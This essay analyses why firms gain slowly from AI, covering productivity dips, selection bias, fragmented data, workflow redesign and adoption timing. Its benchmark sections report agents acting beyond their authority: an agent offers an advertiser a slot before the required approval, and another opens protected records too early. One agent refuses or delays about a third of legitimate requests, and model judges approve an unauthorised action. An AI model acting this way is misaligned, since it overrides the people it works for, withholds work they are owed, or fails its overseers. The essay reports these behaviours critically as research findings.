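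Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which helps explain the loss. Older plants did worst. They tended to drop established routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these routines could explain about half of the productivity loss at older plants. A firm that automates a process can avoid some of the damage by keeping such routines until it knows what they are for.

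Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker up to 2021. But that comparison includes only firms that survived, so it leaves out any that adopted AI and failed, and makes early adoption look better than it was.

An initial dip delays the benefit of being ahead. Suppose redesigning its work costs the insurer $20 million during the first year and then saves it $50 million a year, and a rival does the same six months later.

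| Months from the insurer's start | Insurer | Rival | Insurer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | −$10 million | 0 | −$10 million |
| 6–12 | −$10 million | −$10 million | 0 |
| 12–18 | +$25 million | −$10 million | +$35 million |
| After 18 | Same saving | Same saving | 0 |

The lead is still worth $25 million in total, but the insurer is $10 million behind for its whole first year. If better tools halve the rival's redesign cost to $10 million, the lead is worth only $15 million. Rented software should need less physical change than AI in a factory, so the insurer's dip may be smaller than the factories'. It would still have to retrain staff and run old and new processes side by side for a while.

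### Strong firms adopt first

Firms that adopted AI early were often doing well before they started. Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the finances of American public companies. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024, about eleven times that of the median company without an account, and nearly seven times as many employees. Adopters had also spent more per employee on overheads and research in the years up to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Some companies without an account may use Claude or another product, so the difference between AI users and non-users could be larger or smaller.

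Economists call this problem selection: firms that choose a treatment differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison can mistake existing differences for effects of the treatment. Yu and colleagues found, for example, that outside the technology sector, deep adopters had much higher stock-market values relative to their assets than firms that reported no AI. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared each company with its own past. Highly valued companies had adopted AI, but there was no sign that adoption had raised their value.

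Consultancies often simply compare companies that lead in using AI with the rest. Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on AI, reported in 2024 that AI leaders had grown revenue 1.5 times as fast as other companies over three years, the same multiple that OpenAI gives in its guide for business leaders. Much of that period came before companies could have built anything substantial on ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of November 2022. The consultancy also chose the AI leaders partly by whether they were getting value from AI, so successful companies were likely to end up in the group.

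Selection alone can produce a ratio of that size. Suppose there are 100 companies whose growth is unaffected by AI. Twenty are well run and grow by 9% a year, and the other 80 grow by 5%. Well-run companies like to try new things, so 15 of them adopt AI early, along with five of the rest. The adopters then grow by (15 × 9 + 5 × 5) / 20, or 8% a year on average. The others grow by (5 × 9 + 75 × 5) / 80, or about 5.3%, so the adopters grow about 1.5 times as fast.

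Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. In the factory data, plants that used more AI in 2021 were no more productive in 2019 than other plants, and by some measures were less productive. Yu and colleagues suggest that outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. If struggling firms adopt AI to catch up, comparing them with healthier firms will understate the benefit.

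A more useful comparison would take firms that were growing at the same rate before any of them adopted AI and check whether the adopters then grew faster. It is better still to choose at random which firms get help, as an experiment with 515 start-ups did.

Even if early adopters' gains are real, firms that start later may gain less from the same tools, because companies tend to adopt first where AI suits their work best. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, has designed a way to measure this with Canadian business records, but has so far tried it only on artificial data. In the meantime, an insurer, for example, should give more weight to results from other insurers, including those whose projects failed, than to the growth rates of software companies.

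## Internal complexity and fragmented data

A capable model can fail at office work because of its own weaknesses or because of the firm it works in. According to the fourth premise, the firm is usually the problem. Supporters of this view mostly have internal complexity in mind, which has six parts:

- many systems, each with some of the facts
- records that contradict each other
- rules that staff follow but nobody has written down
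- access rights, which limit who may open which records
- approvals that an action needs before it can go ahead
- exceptions to the usual rules

A firm has fragmented data when its facts lie in many systems and the records disagree.

### A refund request

Suppose a customer writes to an online furniture shop on 5 April. Her $900 table arrived with a crack, and she wants her money back. The shop has given a model access to its customer database, its order system and its refund policy. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires the manager's approval for refunds above $500.

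The database contains two customers with her name, so the model has to find the right one and then the delivery date. The order system gives 3 March, 33 days before her email, while the courier's record gives 9 March, 27 days before. She qualifies only by the courier's date. A long-serving employee could settle this at once, because she knows the order system records the day a table leaves the warehouse. She also remembers that the maker sent a faulty batch in February and the shop agreed to refund all of those tables, however late the customer complained.

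A new clerk would probably ask her. The model already has a date and a rule that seem to answer the question, so it may refuse the refund without a check with staff. To pay the refund, it needs approval from the manager, who is on holiday, and nobody has recorded who stands in. It also needs the customer's bank details, which staff may open only after the approval.

| What the model must establish | What it can find | What settles the question |
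|---|---|---|
| Which customer is asking | Two people with the same name | The order number |
| When the table arrived | 3 March or 9 March | Knowing what the order system's date means |
| Whether the 30-day limit applies | A policy that does not mention the faulty batch | The shop's agreement to refund the batch |
| Who may approve $900 | The manager, who is away | A decision about who stands in |
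| When it may open her bank details | The access rules | A recorded approval |

If the model got each of these right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would handle the whole refund correctly only about 77% of the time.

Researchers have described similar problems in more realistic settings. The test company in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) has three contacts called John Chen: an outside lawyer who works for the company, another who no longer does, and an employee. An agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong one leaks it. *RUBICON* (2026) gives an example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose data warehouse lists buildings by number instead of by name. A model is unlikely to have learned such conventions in training, because most company data is private.

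### What business use of Claude suggests

Anthropic has looked for signs of missing information in its own customers' use of Claude. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied a million exchanges from August 2025 that businesses had sent through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets a firm's own software call the model. Anthropic's software matched each exchange to a task on a US government list of what people do in different jobs.

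For each task, the researchers measured the average length of customers' inputs, including instructions and files, and of Claude's replies. They divided each figure by its average across all tasks, so a score of 1.5 meant 50% longer than average. Tasks near the top for output length, such as designing experiments, produced more than four times as much text as those near the bottom, such as answering questions about a shop's goods.

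Tasks with 1% more input had about 0.38% more output, so the relation is roughly

output length ∝ (input length)^0.38

On that curve, a task with twice the input has about 30% more output. Customers pay for the text they send, so they have a reason to send only what the task requires. Appel and colleagues infer that complex tasks need disproportionately more information, and that access to it may limit businesses more than the model's ability does. For example, to plan how to sell to a major customer, Claude might need both the sales database and information that only the account managers have. Code, by contrast, is usually in one place. Computer and mathematical work made up 44% of the API use in the study.

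They also found that price mattered fairly little. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost went with about 0.29% less use. This is consistent with something other than price holding firms back, but it doesn't show that fragmented data is the cause.

The study measured only the length of texts, not how many systems the information came from or how hard it was to collect. Output length is also a poor measure of difficulty, since the refund model might read several long records and write only "approve". The researchers mention another possible explanation in a footnote, that some models make worse use of long inputs. A firm that gave up on a task because it could not assemble the data would leave no exchanges to study. Anthropic also benefits from an explanation that places the obstacle in the customer's files. The study therefore gives the fourth premise only weak support.

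### Finding the facts

Benchmarks can test the premise more directly, because researchers can change the data and keep the model the same. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), Ma, Shankar and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building agents to answer questions from company data. Four difficulties recurred: the facts were in several databases, the same item had different codes in each, some answers were inside free text, and some questions required specialist knowledge. The researchers could not publish the companies' data, so they made public data messy in the same ways.

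They then asked 104 questions. GPT-5.5, the best of the three models they tested, got 57% right. With five attempts at each question, it got 70% right at least once. (Newer models have since replaced all three.) Surprisingly, hints about how the data was messy made little difference. Without them, two models did slightly better and the third scored four points lower.

An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed only 11% to looking in the wrong place. It attributed nearly all the rest to a bad plan or a mistake in carrying it out. In one case, a search for "male" also matched "female". Such mistakes come from the model, so a better model should make fewer of them.

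In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how having to search through a company's files affects an agent's work. A pharmaceutical company donated its records, and the researchers removed names and rewrote the documents. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on real events at the company. Three agents did each task both with every file that an employee in that job could open, which meant 775 files for some jobs, and with only the files an expert had picked, usually about nine.

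| | All the employee's files | Files picked by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the evidence it needed | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Work met the experts' criteria | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Work met the criteria once the agent had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |

Selecting the relevant files for the agent removed just over a quarter of the failures, but the rest still happened. Extra files did no harm once the agent had found what it needed. The study, published in September 2026, is small and covers one company, and the size of the effect is uncertain. It also leaves out a large part of internal complexity, because the researchers made sure that the files contained enough evidence for every criterion, so nothing depended on an employee's memory.

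On one task, however, agents scored 13 points lower when they had only the files that experts had selected. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records the agents needed to understand the evidence. A firm can make the same mistake when it selects files for its model.

### Knowing who may decide

An agent that has all the facts can still do something it has no right to do. *CoworkerBench* (2026), by Barres, Mekala and colleagues, puts agents in a simulated office for a day, with other AI models playing their coworkers. The 100 tasks were designed to be technically easy, with the difficulty in the relations between people. Many of the researchers work at Mercor, which supplies AI laboratories with data and tests made by human experts.

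The eleven models passed 92.8% of the technical checks on average, but only 69.7% of those that depended on other people's roles and authority. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% all three times. In one task, it played a television scheduler who had to move an advertiser's programme. In two of its three attempts, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. The advertiser's contract, which the agent had in its files, required the manager's agreement first.

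These scores probably understate how agents would do in an ordinary office, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Professionals who took the agent's place scored more than 20 points below the average agent on most kinds of check, but only one point below it on discretion and fairness. The professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times too fast, so an experienced employee would probably have done better.

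*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested a situation similar to the refund. Agents received requests such as paying an invoice to a new recipient. Each request came in two versions with the same wording, but the company's records permitted it in only one. To pass, an agent had to do the permitted work and break no rules in the other version. In November 2026 the best of 11 model set-ups, again GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of 100 deliberately hard tasks.

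Google's Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost the same but failed for nearly opposite reasons. Gemini never took a forbidden action such as making a payment, but it opened protected records too early in about a third of the cases where the request was not allowed. Astra seldom did that, but it refused or put off about a third of the legitimate requests. In the furniture shop, Gemini would look at the customer's bank details before anyone had approved the refund, while Astra might refuse or delay a refund she was owed.

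The researchers then wrote a separate set of tasks and gave four models a checklist of about sixty words, which named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm but not the answers. On the 12 tasks with restricted records, success rose from 31–86%, depending on the model, to 97–100%. The sample is small, and only the largest of the four gains was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But the models evidently could follow the rules once they knew which ones applied. A firm can write a checklist like this in an afternoon if someone there knows which policies and conditions to include.

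### The US federal government

A government agency often cannot change its own rules as easily as a shop can. Forty-one US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, about five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Of the uses with a reported stage, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet gone live. The counts are rough because agencies compile their own lists, and some included ordinary statistical software.

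Brookings describes several causes of delay:

- **Budgets.** Agencies start planning their spending a year and a half before the financial year begins. If AI prices fall 13-fold a year, work priced at $10 million at that point would cost about $210,000 when the year began.
- **Security approval.** An agency approves a system as it stands on one date, and a major change usually means another review. AI suppliers change their models every few months.
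- **Feedback.** An agency that wants to survey the public about a new service may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six to nine months.
- **Staff.** From the start of 2025, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.
- **Caution.** Officials who try something new often depend on a supportive superior for protection if it fails.

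Old computer systems and poor control of data are only some of the obstacles to using AI in a public agency. Several others are rules that Congress or the White House would have to change. These rules are internal to the government as a whole, but the agency that wants to use AI cannot remove them.

Slow adoption in government may also be dangerous. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that a government without good AI tools may be unable to respond to emergencies caused by AI, and may lose the ability to oversee companies that use AI much better than it does. She also worries that a government that moves slowly now may have to rush later, for example after a cyberattack, and skip testing. She thinks data makes AI harder for governments to adopt than earlier technologies, because much of it is sensitive, agencies handle it under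 different rules, and some is still on paper.

Vaintrob also warns that careless adoption could give suppliers or insiders influence over government decisions. One reader of her essay thought she still underrated the risks, because officials who depend on AI would be less willing to restrict it. He compared it with Microsoft Office, which the government would struggle to ban even if it proved dangerous. He also objected that she had offered no evidence that gradual adoption is safer, and argued that regulation suffers more from a lack of will than of competence. Another reader suggested that governments have some advantages, such as large private datasets and enough money for big one-off costs.

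Vaintrob replied that regulation needs both will and competence, and that a government with no expertise of its own would depend on its suppliers even more. She also said the datasets are useful only if agencies can access them.

The worry about dependence is reasonable but not decisive. President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's models applied even to agencies that had built services on them. Whether gradual adoption is safer is harder to judge, because extra time allows more testing only if agencies use it for that. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses already in operation lacked some required information about how the agency was managing the risks. Speeding up adoption without fixing these gaps would add to the danger Vaintrob describes.

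### What a better model can work out

The main objection to preparing data for AI is that better models will soon be able to handle messy data, so money spent on cleaning it now is wasted. This is probably true for much of the mess. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, most errors came from poor planning and execution, which are likely to improve. The agents in Hua and Lian's study did just as well among hundreds of files once they had found the right one, so better search would remove most of the disadvantage of having so many files.

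A model could solve the problem of the furniture shop's two dates. It could compare thousands of orders, find that the order system's date is nearly always a few days before the courier's, and infer that the earlier one is the dispatch date. It could also match records of the same customer under different spellings, or convert old product codes into new ones.

If a shop has never decided who may approve refunds while the manager is away, a model can't find the answer by searching. It could predict the answer from past refunds, but these include favours and mistakes, and even a correct prediction wouldn't give anyone the authority to pay. Similarly, an insurer's sales and claims departments may record different values for the same building because the records serve different purposes. A model can point out the conflict and suggest a reason, but someone at the insurer has to decide which value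 counts if the building burns down, subject to the contract and the law.

Some problems fall between these two kinds because the firm has settled the rules but models fail to notice or respect them. Barres and colleagues found that more capable models did better on their benchmark overall. But when they let models reason for longer, failures to act fell by 30% and failures to hold back by only 10%. General capability also did not reliably predict which models kept information confidential, although that result is based on only 36 checks.

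Having a second model check the first may not help. The researchers asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the list of checks. All five approved both days on which the television scheduler had made its unauthorised offer.

Whether cleaning data is a waste also depends on what the messy data prevents. Suppose the hypothetical insurer could clean its claims records by hand for $5 million, and in a year a model will be able to do it for almost nothing. If the messy records block the whole $50 million yearly saving, waiting for the model costs ten times as much as cleaning them now. If the insurer can start without clean records, it should leave them as they are.

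Recording decisions is a better investment because a new model does not make them obsolete. If ten senior employees each spent 20 hours, at $100 an hour, agreeing which records count, who may approve what and which exceptions still hold, the work would cost $20,000. The insurer's saving is worth nearly $1 million a week, so the work would pay for itself even if it brought the saving forward by only a few hours. The employees will also find rules that serve no purpose, such as a second approval for very small payments, which the insurer can drop before it automates anything.

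## From faster tasks to automated workflows

Good records and clear rules help a model do an office task correctly, but the firm's gain also depends on the work around that task. Supporters of the fourth premise argue that access to AI brings little until a firm reorganises, because work finished faster at one stage just waits at a later one.

### Three ways to use a model on a claim

When a customer claims for storm damage, the insurer has to record the claim, check that the policy covers it, ask for photographs, estimate the repair cost, approve the payment and send the money.

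A claims handler gets help with a task when they ask a model to draft a request for photographs, then correct and send it. The insurer automates a task when its software has the model check the cover on every new claim without anyone asking. It automates the workflow when a new claim sets off every step of handling it and staff see only the claims the model can't settle.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) classifies steps by whether a person checks the result. In its theory, a person always checks an AI step that stands alone. A step counts as automated only if its output goes straight into another AI step. The paper calls a run of connected AI steps a chain, and a person checks the chain's final output. This is too strict for low-stakes work, since nobody reads everything a spam filter removes. But it explains why automating several neighbouring steps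 can save much more than automating the same number of scattered ones, because one check covers the whole chain.

### Waiting time

Suppose an insurer takes ten days to pay a storm claim, with two days of work and eight days of waiting for photographs, a surveyor or a manager's approval. If AI makes the work five times faster, the work takes 0.4 days and the customer gets the money after 8.4 days. If the insurer halved the waiting instead, the customer would get the money after six days, without any AI.

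This calculation measures the customer's wait, not the insurer's wage costs. The insurer pays for 0.4 days of work instead of two, a saving of 80%, however long the file sits in a queue. Faster tasks alone can therefore lower an insurer's costs, as long as it uses the freed hours. But to settle claims sooner than its competitors, it has to reduce the time claims spend waiting.

People who urge firms to redesign their work sometimes blur this difference. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, imagines a workflow of ten equally long steps in which AI doubles the speed of one. The whole workflow then takes 5% less time, which he considers a poor result. For the invented insurer, 5% of office costs is $50 million a year.

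Faster work can also lengthen a queue. If a manager at an insurer can approve 40 payments a day and AI lets claims handlers prepare 60 instead of 40, 100 more payments will be waiting for approval after five working days. The insurer gets nothing from the extra speed until it changes the approval process, perhaps by letting handlers pay small claims themselves.

### Errors in a chain of steps

Removing human checks shortens the wait but lets more errors through. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, with independent errors as in the refund example, all ten succeed in

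0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of cases

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of about ten steps succeeds in 90% of cases. A small improvement in a model can therefore make a long chain practical. Demirer and colleagues show that a firm may gain little from better models for a while, then gain a lot at once when it becomes worth handing a longer run of steps to AI. They suggest this as one cause of the J-curve.

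Human review changes the result, at a price. Suppose a person checks the finished work and the AI starts again whenever the check finds an error. If one check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected checking time in Demirer and colleagues' model is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The table applies this to the ten steps, and adds a less careful reviewer who misses one faulty result in ten.

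| How the firm checks | Cases that end up right | Checks per case |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | 0 |
| At the end, reviewer misses nothing | 100% | 1.7 |
| After every step, reviewer misses nothing | 100% | 10.5 |
| At the end, reviewer misses one in ten | 94% | 1.6 |
| After every step, reviewer misses one in ten | 95% | 10.5 |

Reviewing a whole claim usually takes longer than reviewing one step, so checking only at the end may save less time than it seems to. With a perfect reviewer, the single check saves time only if it takes less than about 6.3 times as long as the check on one step. It could easily take longer than that if the reviewer has to reconstruct everything the AI did.

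Software can do some of the checking, for example by testing whether a payment matches the approved amount. If it caught every failure and the AI retried each failed step once, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the chain about 98%. This again assumes that errors are independent, meaning a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A model that misreads a date because the record is misleading will probably misread it again. If half of the failures at each step recurred on every attempt, one retry would raise the chain's success rate only from 60% to 77%.

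The chain succeeds more often when errors tend to fall on the same cases. If the same 5% of claims caused all the failures at every step, the chain would succeed 95% of the time. The insurer could then look for what those claims have in common and send them to staff from the start.

Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to handle a claim and 10 minutes to check a finished one. If the AI tries again until its work passes, the employee spends about 17 minutes per claim. If the employee takes over whenever the first attempt fails, the average is 34 minutes. Both save time, but they would lead to quite different staffing plans. The insurer can't know which figure is closer to its actual average until it sees how often a second attempt succeeds.

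Demirer and colleagues' theory shows that giving AI a step it usually fails can save time, because retries take little human time. They describe three steps that take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes. (They don't specify the unit of time, so minutes are assumed here.) AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does the first two and AI does the third, which takes 35.4 minutes of human time on average. If AI does all three and a person spends four minutes checking each attempt, the average falls to 15.6 minutes. Giving the middle step to a person would break the chain and leave the long first step without a quick check.

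That calculation assumes further attempts cost nothing except the check, and on average the firm needs almost four. Checking only at the end would be a bad plan if the middle step paid a claim or sent a letter, because the AI cannot reverse either. An insurer should put a check before any step that is hard to undo, even where the arithmetic favours a single check at the end.

The order of the steps also affects whether AI saves time. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two steps AI does well are next to each other, the same model can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

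Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining data on which tasks people give to Claude with the order of steps in business processes. The steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than chance would predict. Among processes with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where these steps were scattered used less AI. The researchers used a language model to order the tasks in many occupations, but found similar results in processes that practitioners had documented. The pattern fits the theory, but it does not show that firms that rearranged their work made more money.

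### Assistants for single tasks

Experiments on single tasks show what a firm can gain from AI without reorganising its work. The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support employees at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared those who already had it with those who did not. The assistant suggested replies, which employees could ignore. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced employees improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

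The assistant ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, and the study began in autumn 2020, according to Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a page of notes on the paper. That model is now many generations old, yet it produced a substantial gain without any change to jobs or process. This is evidence against a strong version of the fourth premise, in which access brings no gain until the firm redesigns its work.

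An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a much smaller effect. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has two Alibaba employees among its authors, reports on 5,940 recently hired support employees in January and February 2024. The company randomly gave about half of them an assistant, based on its own Qwen models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Employees with access identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall.

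Waiting helps explain the difference. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened chats by only about 8%. Employees can spend much of the remaining time contacting the seller or getting a solution approved, which the assistant could not do. They also used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would shorten chats by about 4%.

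Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Among the employees with the best earlier ratings, the assistant led to worse ratings and more repeat contacts. These employees handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away from each customer. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its support employees the day after the experiment ended.

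These results imply very different savings for the insurer. Suppose a third of its office work resembles customer support, and that this third costs $333 million a year. Resolving 15% more issues an hour would cut the cost of the same work by 13%, or about $43 million. Cutting the time by 1.1% would save less than $4 million. The insurer should measure its own process before assuming either figure.

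### One person with AI or a team of two

A third experiment, described in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, took place at the consumer-goods maker Procter & Gamble. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, 791 employees developed ideas for real products. The researchers varied both the tool and the way people worked, randomly assigning employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. The AI was GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July workshop.

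Experts who did not know how a proposal had come about then scored its quality.

| Who wrote the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | About 6% higher |
| One person with AI | About 10% higher |
| Two people with AI | About 10% higher |

If the company had given AI to its existing pairs and changed nothing else, the improvement would have been too small to distinguish from chance. If it let one person with AI do the early work, it could get proposals at least as good as a pair's with half the staff time. It would also avoid some waiting, since managers told the researchers that the two departments had trouble finding times to meet.

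Smaller teams are not best for every purpose. Pairs with AI had about a 15% chance of writing a proposal that ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% for one person without AI. People with AI were also worse at picking the best of their first five ideas. A company that needs one outstanding product may prefer to keep pairs.

The experiment lasted a day, and most partners hardly knew each other. It measured the quality of proposals, not product sales. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School in those years, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant for the company.

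The assistants in all three experiments wrote text for a person to use, whereas current agents can look up an order, contact the seller and issue a refund. Agents could shorten the parts of an Alibaba chat that the assistant did not help with. The measured gains are now a poor guide to what AI can save, but the experiments still show how the work around a task can limit the gain from speeding it up.

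### The experiment with 515 start-ups

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tests the premise most directly. It studies the difficulty of finding where AI creates value in a firm's production, which it calls the mapping problem. The sample was 515 young companies in an online training programme run by the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025. The median company had four people. More than half had launched a product, and about a third had revenue.

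All the companies received the same access to leading models, about $25,000 in credits and software, and a three-hour technical class each week. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups, which differed mainly in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 companies in the control group studied general business methods, such as how to describe an ideal customer and test an idea. The other 255 studied examples of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of each process before and after.

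FazeShift is a start-up that collects payments for other businesses. As Nielsen describes it, the old process had eight steps, and clerks copied information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift had AI run all eight steps and left staff only the cases the AI flagged. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, one product manager used AI to release features that had previously needed a team. Gamma also had to start testing whether the AI's changes improved the product.

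The workshops had large effects:

| Outcome | Companies that studied AI cases, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 compared with 6.1, or 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | No change |

In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau reports that both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts. The extra uses of AI were mostly in product development, strategy and running the business. The additional tasks were also internal, such as building products and financial models, and the companies did not meet more customers or investors.

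Both groups had the same models and technical training, so neither the models nor the training can explain the difference. This is good evidence that firms can miss valuable uses of tools they already have. Founders with technical backgrounds did not gain more from the workshops than other founders, which suggests that a lack of technical skill is not the main obstacle.

But what the companies learned was easy to pass on. An hour a week of studying other firms' examples was enough to teach them, and a latecomer could study the same examples. The experiment supports the claim that knowing where to use AI is valuable, but it doesn't show that the first firm to find out can keep the knowledge to itself.

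### How certain the revenue gain is

The revenue figure is the least certain of the main results. Kim and colleagues found the largest gains among the top tenth of companies by revenue. New companies can also grow from nothing in a few weeks. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, mentions one that automated its bid preparation and went from zero to $40,000 in revenue during the programme, with four customers.

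A few companies with large gains can nearly double a group's total revenue. Suppose two groups each have 250 companies, of which 120 earn $1,000 each and the rest earn nothing. If ten companies in one group earn an extra $10,800 each and the other 240 gain nothing, that group's revenue rises from $120,000 to $228,000, or 1.9 times the other group's.

*The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides' notes on the paper, suggests that something like this may have happened. It points to a chart in which 48.1% of the control group had revenue, compared with 46.6% of the companies that studied AI cases. If the chart shows the end of the programme, the workshops did not increase the share of companies with revenue, although some companies earned much more.

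The researchers planned to limit the effect of extreme values. In *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, the plan they registered in September 2025, they said they would cap financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles, replacing anything higher with the value at that point. The largest gains were in the range that such a cap cuts, so the estimate could depend a good deal on how they treated a few companies. The plan also listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the company survived for six months, but six months had not yet passed when the paper came out in March 2026.

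Buteau also reports an estimate that each extra use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This adds little independent support because it is the same revenue gain divided among the extra uses. Compounded over 2.7 uses, 26% each comes to about 1.9 times the revenue. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by adding uses, but they taught business models too. One case described Ranger, a software-testing company that first sold a service done by hand, automated it later and so put off raising money. Founders who heard that story may have asked for less capital because of the advice, not because AI had made them more efficient.

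The companies reported their own uses of AI and their progress, though outsiders reviewed the reports. The researchers did not measure the quality of the work. The blogger behind thinkingaides was alarmed by a start-up that used an agent to plan clinical trials without an expert to check the plans. Companies can complete more tasks within ten weeks, but serious mistakes may take longer to come to light.

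### Larger firms

A company of four can change how it works in an afternoon because it has few old systems to replace and no department that would lose staff or authority. *AI Native Firms*, a study of start-ups built around AI, finds that they are 25% smaller than other start-ups of the same age and industry, and that their shares of managers and entry-level staff are about 15% lower. An established insurer that copied their processes would still have its managers, contracts and customers.

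Established firms also have less room for the kind of gain that drove the start-up results. Two new customers can double a start-up's revenue, which the insurer cannot do by processing claims faster. Large firms may come closer to matching the start-ups in the number of useful applications they find than in revenue gains, because their employees also tend to look first at their own tasks. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on large firms.

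Large companies have found it easier to start automating customer service than to judge the results. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of customer chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees and had cut the time to resolve a request from 11 minutes to under two. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant, which went on handling most chats.

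Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work an automated voice system would leave for its staff. In July 2025 it planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

A firm can overestimate how much time automation will save. Suppose an automated system takes 1,000 calls and settles 600 of them. If each call used to take an employee six minutes, the firm might expect to save 60% of the time. But the 400 callers who still need a person are likely to have harder problems, and they may have to explain everything again. If those calls take ten minutes each, employees spend 4,000 minutes on the phone instead of 6,000, a saving of only a third. A firm that had already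 cut 60% of its staff would have too few people to handle the remaining calls.

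## Whether to deploy now, run a pilot or wait

Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts within weeks. A firm that has rebuilt a whole process around AI cannot undo that so easily, and if the models turn out too weak, it loses most of the money it spent. The fifth premise, that being early is worth more than it costs, therefore depends partly on timing.

### What it is worth to decide later

The insurer's $20 million redesign saves $50 million a year if the model is good enough. Suppose current models have a 20% chance of being good enough, and next year's certainly will be. Going ahead now gives the insurer a 20% chance of an extra year of savings, worth $10 million on average, and an 80% chance of wasting $20 million, which costs $16 million on average. It is therefore $6 million better off on average if it waits a year, even though the project is well worth doing.

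Economists call this advantage option value, which is what it is worth to be able to decide later, when more is known. It does not always outweigh the savings a firm gives up by waiting. If current models are good enough with probability p, the insurer should go ahead now when

50p > 20(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 29%.

The insurer has a reason to wait because the technology is improving. If models never improved, a redesign that failed this year would also fail next year, so the insurer would gain nothing by waiting. If better tools also halved the cost of the redesign by next year, going ahead now would need a 33% chance of success.

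There is some evidence that firms hold back. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) cites a study by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after the public launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this partly to the value of waiting.

### Three choices in Tewari's model

The insurer's sum leaves out two things. An early system that works may still age badly, and a firm can do something between building and waiting. Gaurav Tewari includes both in a model with two dates, now and later. A firm's surplus in each period, before the cost of setting up the system, is

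A × k × m

where A is the value of the use case, k is the organisation's capability (its data, skills and understanding of its own work) and m is the quality of the models on the market. Because the three multiply, better models are worth more to a more capable firm.

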